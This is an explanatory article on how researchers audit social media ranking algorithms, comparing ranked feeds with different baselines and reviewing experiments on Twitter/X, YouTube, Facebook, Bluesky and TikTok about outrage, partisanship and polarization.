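Twitter could measure the effect of its ranked timeline because it had a holdback group. Outside researchers seldom have such a comparison group, but they can record what a recommender shows to a set of real or artificial accounts and compare it with a baseline they choose. Audits of the same platform sometimes seem to contradict each other, often because the researchers chose different baselines.

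### Amplification depends on the baseline

Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed express outrage, compared with 20 of every 100 in the baseline. Then

amplification = 30 ÷ 20 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 per cent

Zero would mean that the two feeds contain the same share of outrage, and a negative number would mean that the ranked feed contains less. The same ranked feed can give very different results, as these invented baselines show:

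| Baseline | Outrage posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 20 | 50% |
| Random sample of all public posts | 10 | 200% |
| Posts that users say they want | 15 | 100% |
| Most-liked posts from followed accounts | 40 | −25% |

All four figures are correct. Comparing the recommended feed with the newest posts from followed accounts shows roughly what the ranker adds to users' own choices of whom to follow. Comparing it with the random sample doesn't separate the ranker's effect from those choices, so the ranker looks worse when a user follows many angry columnists.

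An audit's result also depends on whether shares are calculated from political posts or from the whole feed. Suppose a ranker raises the angry share of political posts from 50 to 60 per cent, but cuts political posts from 40 to 30 per cent of the feed. Angry political posts then fall from 20 to 18 in every 100 posts. An auditor could truthfully report 20 per cent amplification as a share of political posts, or a 10 per cent reduction as a share of the feed.

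Most of the audits below use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline, but ordering posts by time also distorts what people see. An account that posts 50 times a day gets about 50 times as many places in the feed as one that posts once, and someone who looks at breakfast sees posts from early that morning. These feeds usually contain only followed accounts, while many ranked feeds add posts from strangers, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of adding those posts from the effect of reordering the rest. The ranker also influences the baseline, as in Twitter's holdback study, partly because people follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, so the measured amplification may be too low.

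### Ways to record a feed

A sock puppet is an account run by a program. The researcher decides everything it watches or clicks, so if puppets with different habits get different feeds, the habits probably caused the difference. Researchers need to run several puppets for each habit, though, because two accounts with identical histories still get somewhat different recommendations.

Making puppets convincing takes work. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 Google accounts, all presented as men between 30 and 40, and gave each a common American name and its own phone number so that Google wouldn't detect them. Simpler methods can give wrong answers. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) compared the recommendations real users got with those from queries to YouTube's programming interface and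 from browsers with no history. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos got more pro-vaccine recommendations, and fewer irrelevant ones, than either automated method suggested. Even a convincing puppet shows only what the recommender offers someone who behaves in a certain way, not how many people behave like that.

Auditors can study real users through donated data, which comes from volunteers who hand over their viewing histories or join a panel that records their browsing. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) drew on 15 months of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans. A panel that large includes some people with rare habits, who seldom turn up in surveys. But a viewing history records only what people clicked, not what else the platform offered them, so it can't show whether they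 were following the recommender or resisting it.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore combined real viewing histories with puppet accounts. Their "counterfactual bots" all start by copying a real person's history. One bot then keeps copying that person while the others follow the recommendations. The comparison shows how the recommendations differ from what the person went on to watch.

A browser extension records what the platform offers to real people, and can collect a baseline for the same person at the same moment. But people have to agree to install it, it usually misses what they see in a phone app, and samples are usually too small to reveal rare behaviour.

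Data from the platform can cover far more people, but the company decides what to release and can stop at any time unless a law requires it to continue. Efstratiou and colleagues note that audits of YouTube multiplied mainly because its programming interface supported them, which it no longer does.

### Twitter's ranked timeline in February 2023

Smitha Milli and colleagues combined an extension with a survey in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and temporarily hid them behind an overlay. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered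 questions about all the tweets in random order.

For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, which the researchers call out-group animosity. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

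| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Out-group animosity | – | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

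An earlier version of the paper reports some of these results as shares of tweets. In the ranked timeline, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological one, a relative increase of 19 per cent. For out-group animosity, the shares were 46 and 38 per cent, a relative increase of 21 per cent. Anger was also more common in the ranked timeline across all tweets, so the result doesn't depend on how many political tweets each timeline contained. Labels from GPT-4 produced similar results to those from readers.

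Tweets from readers' political opponents made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological timeline, while the share from readers' own side barely changed. Readers also had a lower opinion of those opponents after reading the ranked timeline.

Readers of the ranked timeline reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test rankers for their ability to bring people back. The last row of the table shows that participants were less keen on the political tweets the ranked timeline chose for them than on the newest ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

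The researchers also used the answers to build a third timeline. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes, I want tweets like this", 0 for indifference and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people evidently wanted fewer attacks on their own side but didn't much mind the rest.

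When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose from only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranker had already selected. A live feed would have thousands of candidates, possibly including civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, against 43 per cent in a 2020 national survey). The audit recorded reactions to single tweets and did not test whether those reactions last.

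### Which accounts gained

In December 2025, Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see whose tweets the ranker favoured. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning ones with 188 left-leaning people of similar age, income, education and other traits. Tweets from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked timelines of 179. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer people in the ranked timelines, and the New York Times 33 fewer. Influencers and provocateurs made up most of the other accounts with the largest gains. Right-leaning accounts gained whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

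The team then examined 2,667 accounts for characteristics associated with gaining or losing readers. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets (ones that stir up controversy or conflict) gained readers. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted, which reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants. Accounts that posted more about politics or posted more links lost readers. Paying for a Twitter Blue subscription made no measurable difference.

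After adjusting for all this, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. They suggest that right-leaning accounts had gained from their behaviour and Musk's attention rather than from their politics as such. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones after the same adjustments, so this explains only part of the gap between left and right.

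These are correlations, and in some the causation could run the other way. Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the ranker was already showing them to him. A language model assigned the "agitating" label, and one of the researchers checked it on 200 tweets and found it reasonably accurate. The news outlets' losses are also hard to interpret because the analysis adjusts for an account's follower count but not for how often it posts. Outlets that publish around the clock fill much of a chronological feed and would lose some of that space under almost any other order. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, also reports that the ranked feed demoted traditional news outlets, but that experiment too used a chronological feed as its baseline.

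### Values, replies and X's ranked feed

People's stated preferences about single tweets can change with their mood. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feed with people's basic values, which are more stable. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated 19 values from a widely used psychological theory, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and installed an extension that collected both their ranked "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

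The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. Using only followed accounts avoids the problem of strangers' posts. Posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society, or tradition were more likely to appear, while posts about caring or dependability were less likely to.

The researchers compared these results with participants' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with the values most common among the accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation between participants' values and those the ranker amplified was −0.15.

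| Correlation with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second, pre-registered study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a slight match for Republicans (0.04). The paper gives a single set of amplified values for the whole sample, so the gap between the parties may mean that the same ranking suits Republicans better, even if X has not learned to promote different values to each group.

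Epstein and colleagues propose that replies cause the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Only 6.8 per cent of participants' reactions were replies, but Twitter's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other reaction counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with a post would then get more posts like it, argue with those, and so on.

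The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of participants' own reactions used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts in the table, which made up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

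Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had worked on the feed, gave better support for the explanation. In response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company had known this. He added that X had changed the ranking a month earlier to give predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, and participants' feeds from 2024 can't confirm a change made in 2026, though repeating the audit could.

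### A baseline for TikTok

A chronological feed is a poor baseline for TikTok because most of what people watch there comes from accounts they don't follow. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports an audit with bots that found a skew towards Republican videos, measured as the share of Republican-aligned videos minus the share of Democratic-aligned ones. Republican videos might simply have been more popular, so the researchers built models to predict what the bots would have seen if recommendations depended only on public signs of engagement, such as a video's views, likes, comments and shares, and its channel's follower count.

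Suppose a bot's feed is 30 per cent Republican and 20 per cent Democratic, a skew of 10 points, and a model based on engagement predicts a skew of 4. The other 6 points need another explanation, but it doesn't have to be a political preference at TikTok. Outsiders can't see how long each kind of viewer watches each video, and a recommender that relies on watch time could produce a skew that like counts wouldn't predict. The company can check whether the skew is an emergent objective by running the same comparison with its own predictions.

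### Does YouTube lead its viewers or follow them?

In 2018 a New York Times article described YouTube as one of the century's most powerful tools for radicalizing people. The fear was that a recommender trained to keep people watching had learned to offer them ever more extreme videos. Researchers have spent years trying to establish whether the recommender does this or whether people who want extreme videos simply find them on YouTube.

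*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest tests, which used 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet played 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened the homepage, and afterwards followed up to 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

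The first video on the homepage matched the puppet's leaning 58.0 per cent of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5 per cent for very-right ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant for very-right puppets moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of puppets came across at least one. Even at 2 per cent per video, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 20 is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent.

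Haroon and colleagues also concluded that the recommender leaned right, while the team that used 360 bots concluded that it leaned left. The two teams sorted videos and viewers differently. Haroon and colleagues inferred a video's slant from the politicians and pundits that people who shared it followed on Twitter, and the other team used a six-way classification from earlier research on YouTube. Neither conclusion is well established until someone applies both classifications to the same recommendations.

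A bigger limitation, which Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, is that their puppets accepted every "up next" recommendation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that this method shows what the recommender offers but not how it affects what people watch. If a viewer would have watched equally extreme videos without following recommendations, the recommender hasn't made that person's viewing more extreme.

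One study used counterfactual bots to compare what people chose to watch with what they would have seen by following recommendations. For each of 125 real viewers, 93 of whom watched far-right channels, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. Of the other three, one always took the top "up next" video, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long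 far-right history.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender, at least since its 2019 changes, doesn't drive typical viewers to extremes, but weaker evidence that it moderates anyone. The copied history reflects more than the real person's preferences, because that person was also getting recommendations and presumably clicked on some. The researchers also classified viewers by all 120 videos, including the 60 used for the comparison. This selects for people who kept watching far-right videos, which makes any recommender look moderate beside them.

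Much of the disagreement again comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a viewer would choose 40 far-right videos out of 100, and the recommender offers 25. Compared with the viewer's own choices, amplification is −37.5 per cent. If the average viewer is offered 2 in 100, this viewer is still offered more than twelve times as many. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method would correctly show that the recommender has a moderating effect, and an auditor who compared puppets with different histories would correctly find that it keeps supplying extremists with far-right videos.

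Evidence from real viewers is consistent with this. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) used a browser plug-in to record what volunteers watched. According to *Systematic review* (2022), a survey of research on YouTube recommendations, 9.2 per cent of the volunteers viewed a video from an extremist channel, and 22.1 per cent viewed one from the Alternative Influence Network, a looser group of reactionary channels. Haroon and colleagues cite Chen's finding that many racially resentful people watch large numbers of such videos and also get recommendations for more. Milli and colleagues, however, point to studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they went looking for them. The same person can seek out these videos and also be recommended more of them, because subscribing to a channel after following a link shows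 demand that the recommender may then serve every day.

To measure how much a recommender affects what people watch, researchers have to change the recommendations and let people choose. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes such experiments, built from YouTube's real recommendation network. After each video, participants picked the next from four options. For some participants, three of the options shared the political perspective of the video they had just watched, and for others two did.

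## Testing what the ranking does to users and to what gets posted

An audit can show that a feed contains more anger than a baseline, but not whether the feed makes readers dislike their opponents more or changes what authors write. To find out about readers, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen people for days or months and then asked everyone in the study the same questions. Some of these experiments found no effect on political attitudes, and others found small ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team changed and asked about.

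### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on users who agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some of these users from ranked feeds to reverse-chronological ones for three months. The users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, and posts from the other side from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge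 or other key attitudes.

The chronological feed removed insults but added untrustworthy content, so the two effects could have cancelled out. People who lost the ranked feed also spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, according to Iyer, so some of them had replaced one ranked feed with another.

Other experiments in the same project made narrower changes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language, but eight pre-registered measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, did not measurably change. Another team hid all reshared posts, which reduced the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent, and also found no difference in polarization. *Untrustworthy sources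 on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

Four null results are stronger evidence than one, but they all come from one company and one election. Participants were also unusual, since only 1.3 per cent of the users who saw the invitation to the reshare experiment joined. Michael Wagner, the academic whose job was to judge the project's rigour, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

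The ranked feed was unusual in those months too. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment, but the 2023 paper did not report this. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

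Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of that difference. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 per cent.

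The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes did not cover the whole experiment. Election misinformation may also have surged, which Bagchi and colleagues say could affect their estimate. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which answers part of the objection. But readers could not have known that the system changed during the experiment.

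The objection applies only indirectly to the findings on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured only what people saw. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed milder than usual, they also made the two groups' feeds more alike, which would make any difference in attitudes harder to find. A company can avoid this kind of dispute about its own tests by keeping a dated log of every ranking change that reaches either group.

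### X's ranking, switched on and off

All the Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had been using ranked feeds for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of turning ranking on. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

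Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76 per cent) had used the ranked feed and 1,206 (24 per cent) the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. It turned the ranking off for some of the ranked-feed users and on for some of the chronological-feed users, and left everyone else on the feed they already used.

Switching the ranking on moved an overall index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25 per cent of users who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party identification and affective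 polarization did not change.

Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these views. The off group was three times as large as the on group, so a lack of participants doesn't explain why no effect was found. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations, again toward conservative views, and its P value implies a standard error of about 0.02. If leaving the ranked feed had undone half of the 0.12 shift, the experiment would probably have detected it.

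Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry arises because people who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it. Among people who switched the ranking on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. These new follows also changed their chronological feeds, which contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the ranking off followed conservative accounts about as often as those who kept it on.

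The explanation is plausible, but the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off were measured in different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to balance such traits did not change the results, but it can't balance unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's feed. A direct test would switch the ranking on for new volunteers, switch it off for half of them some weeks later, and keep surveying both groups.

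The size of the effect is slightly surprising given how little the political balance of the feed changed. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, but participants still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones there. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Conservative posts may persuade people who already lean conservative while liberal posts don't affect them, or the ranked feed may differ in ways that the labels did not capture.

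Because of this asymmetry, taking a ranker away from long-standing users is a poor way for companies to find out what it has done to them. Randomly assigning new accounts to different feeds gives a better comparison, because those users have not yet followed accounts that the ranker suggested.

### Moving hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the posts' topics, authors and age. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's ranking and moved only one kind of post.

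The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

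The trial took place in July and August 2024 and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed all hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

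People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals were wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees), so either effect could be close to zero. Still, the results came from separate groups of people, and both went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Each effect equals about three years of change in affective polarization, by the researchers' comparison with the long-term trend in the United States.

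Short surveys inside the feed showed that anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when participants saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on anger probably faded quickly. Nearly three-quarters of participants said the extension didn't affect their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

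The two effects were about equally large, which is odd because the first group's exposure fell by 91 per cent, while the second group's rose by only 23 per cent, and the typical person in the second group got about five extra posts a day. The inserted posts might have had an unusually strong effect, or the similarity might be a coincidence, which the wide intervals allow. The trial is not a sound basis for calculating the effect per hostile post until someone repeats it with several different doses.

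The experiment showed that hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party, but it did not test whether X's ranking promotes those posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In their data, ranking by engagement would therefore tend to promote political posts, but not hostile ones over moderate ones. Moving the hostile posts did not significantly change time spent, reposts or likes, although a larger trial might have found small differences.

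### Three feeds built from scratch

Brady and colleagues' Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election, the source of the outrage classifier described earlier, did not depend on a company's ranker. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in reverse-chronological order, and one reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts while promoting constructive posts.

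Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. The ranker's purpose did not change between the two periods. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school, gives a rise of 57.3 per cent in political posts after the election. The two accounts may use different measures.

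The engagement-based feed also changed what participants believed about other people. Compared with participants who had the chronological feed, they thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They were also less accurate in judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts disagree about the direction of the error. In the university's release, William Brady, who led the research, says users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, and quotes Brady suggesting that they had seen toxic posters meet resistance. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the release's description of the result as unexpected.

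Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, but this is limited evidence that the feeds had no effect on their behavior. The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* shows that participants had to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so the experiment's rules partly determined how much they used Bluesky. Kellogg Insight also reports that hardly anyone engaged with toxic or highly charged posts on any feed, so there were few events in which to detect a difference.

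Referees had worried about this before the experiment began. In the published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, one noted that the planned experiment could detect effects as small as 0.10 standard deviations, but effects on attitudes in earlier field experiments were much smaller. Another compared the plan to measure what each feed contained to a "manipulation check", a test of whether the researchers' algorithms did what they were built to do. That criticism applies most to the third feed, which was less toxic partly because the researchers had designed it to demote toxic posts. More interestingly, people who used this feed said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did.

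The referees also objected that the original plan would recruit people who didn't use Bluesky and give them new, anonymous accounts. The final experiment used people already active there, which makes it more realistic, though Bluesky's users lean left and its network is far smaller than Facebook's.

### Five rankers for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes to a feed could reduce polarization over a longer period. They invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three, and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The trial had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 election.

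Two of the algorithms promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. One of the two also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth showed political posts that a language model predicted people in both parties would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

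Averaged over all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Only two algorithms had significant effects individually. The one that demoted outrage as well as promoting bridging posts reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

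Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking evidently did not maximize these users' desktop time. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. A company that measured only polarization would have missed this decline.

Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes. The effect on polarization was significant at the 5 per cent level but apparently not at the 1 per cent level, so it would fail a strict Bonferroni correction, which requires 0.5 per cent for ten outcomes. However, the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method. A small reduction in polarization seems likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

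The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw unaltered feeds on their phones, which probably diluted the effect. Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed.

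### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and length | Political attitudes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological | Consenting users, three months | No significant effect | Much less time spent |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | Facebook: a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377, around the 2020 election | No measurable effect | Less uncivil language |
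| Gauthier and colleagues, on | X: chronological to ranked | 1,206, seven weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative; polarization unchanged | More conservative accounts followed |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | X: ranked to chronological | 3,759, seven weeks | No significant effect | No significant change in accounts followed |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer | X: hostile posts moved down | 727, seven days of changes | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Less anger while scrolling |
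| Piccardi and colleagues, more | X: hostile posts added | 529, seven days of changes | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | More anger while scrolling |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky: engagement-based against chronological | 2,000 across three feeds, eight weeks | Others seemed more partisan | No significant change in own behaviour |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit: five new algorithms | 9,386, six months | Polarization down 0.027 SD | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

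The direction of the switch explains part of the pattern. Both experiments that moved people from a ranked to a chronological feed found no effect on attitudes, while the one that moved people the other way found one. But removing content can have an effect, as it did when Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts from every source, including accounts that participants had chosen to follow. A chronological feed still shows people everything posted by the angry columnists they follow.

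Changing the political part of a feed should also have less effect on people who see little political content. On Facebook in 2020, political information and news made up only a small fraction of what users saw. In the feeds Piccardi and colleagues studied, 32 per cent of posts were about politics or social issues, but participants had to have some politics in their feeds to qualify.

Even a successful change to a feed may have an effect too small for most experiments to detect. When researchers measure an effect d in standard deviations, the earlier sample-size formula becomes n = 16/d² people per group. An effect of 0.12 needs about 1,100 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 needs nearly 18,000. Surveying people beforehand reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that already existed. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the number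 needed to detect an effect of 0.03 falls by about four-fifths, to roughly 3,400 per group. Brady and colleagues had fewer than 700 people per feed, although they surveyed them every week.

Researchers also measured different outcomes. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale from liberal to conservative, and a ranker moves everyone up by 3 points. The parties are still 40 points apart, so polarization is unchanged, although the whole population has become more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported almost no effect if they had asked only about parties. Views on a recent news story are probably easier to change than decades-old loyalties, and a team that suspects political effects should measure both.

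The platform's influence on the results is harder to judge. X in 2023 had a different owner, ranker and audience from Facebook in 2020, and no experiment in the table tested the same switch on both in the same year. Stray and colleagues came closest, and found that the effects on time spent differed between platforms.

### What authors learn from being rewarded

These experiments all changed what participants read without meaningfully changing how many people read the participants' own posts. Brady and colleagues, for example, changed the feeds of 2,000 people on Bluesky, which had more than five million registered users in early 2024. An angry post by one of these people therefore reached about the same audience whichever feed its author was using. The finding that participants did not post differently tells us very little about how people would post if a whole network rewarded outrage.

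Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect their algorithms to work better if a platform used them for everyone, because users would then gain from writing constructive posts. That may happen, but users could also learn which phrases a bridging classifier scores highly and add them to the same attacks.

There is some direct evidence that rewards influence what people post. How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks (Brady et al., 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that users whose outrage attracted more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. This pattern could have another cause, since a scandal that keeps unfolding can increase both the likes on today's angry tweet and the anger in tomorrow's. The paper also reports two experiments, with 240 people in total, which supported the idea that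 feedback teaches people to express outrage. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but they can't show how much of the outrage on a real platform comes from this kind of learning.

*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, examines a different part of the loop, in which users' reactions change the ranking and the ranking changes what later users click. In its mathematical model, each post and each user has a position on a line. Users arrive one after another, are more likely to click on posts near the top of the ranking, and sometimes also like or share a post close to their own position. A click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares. The most popular posts move to the top.

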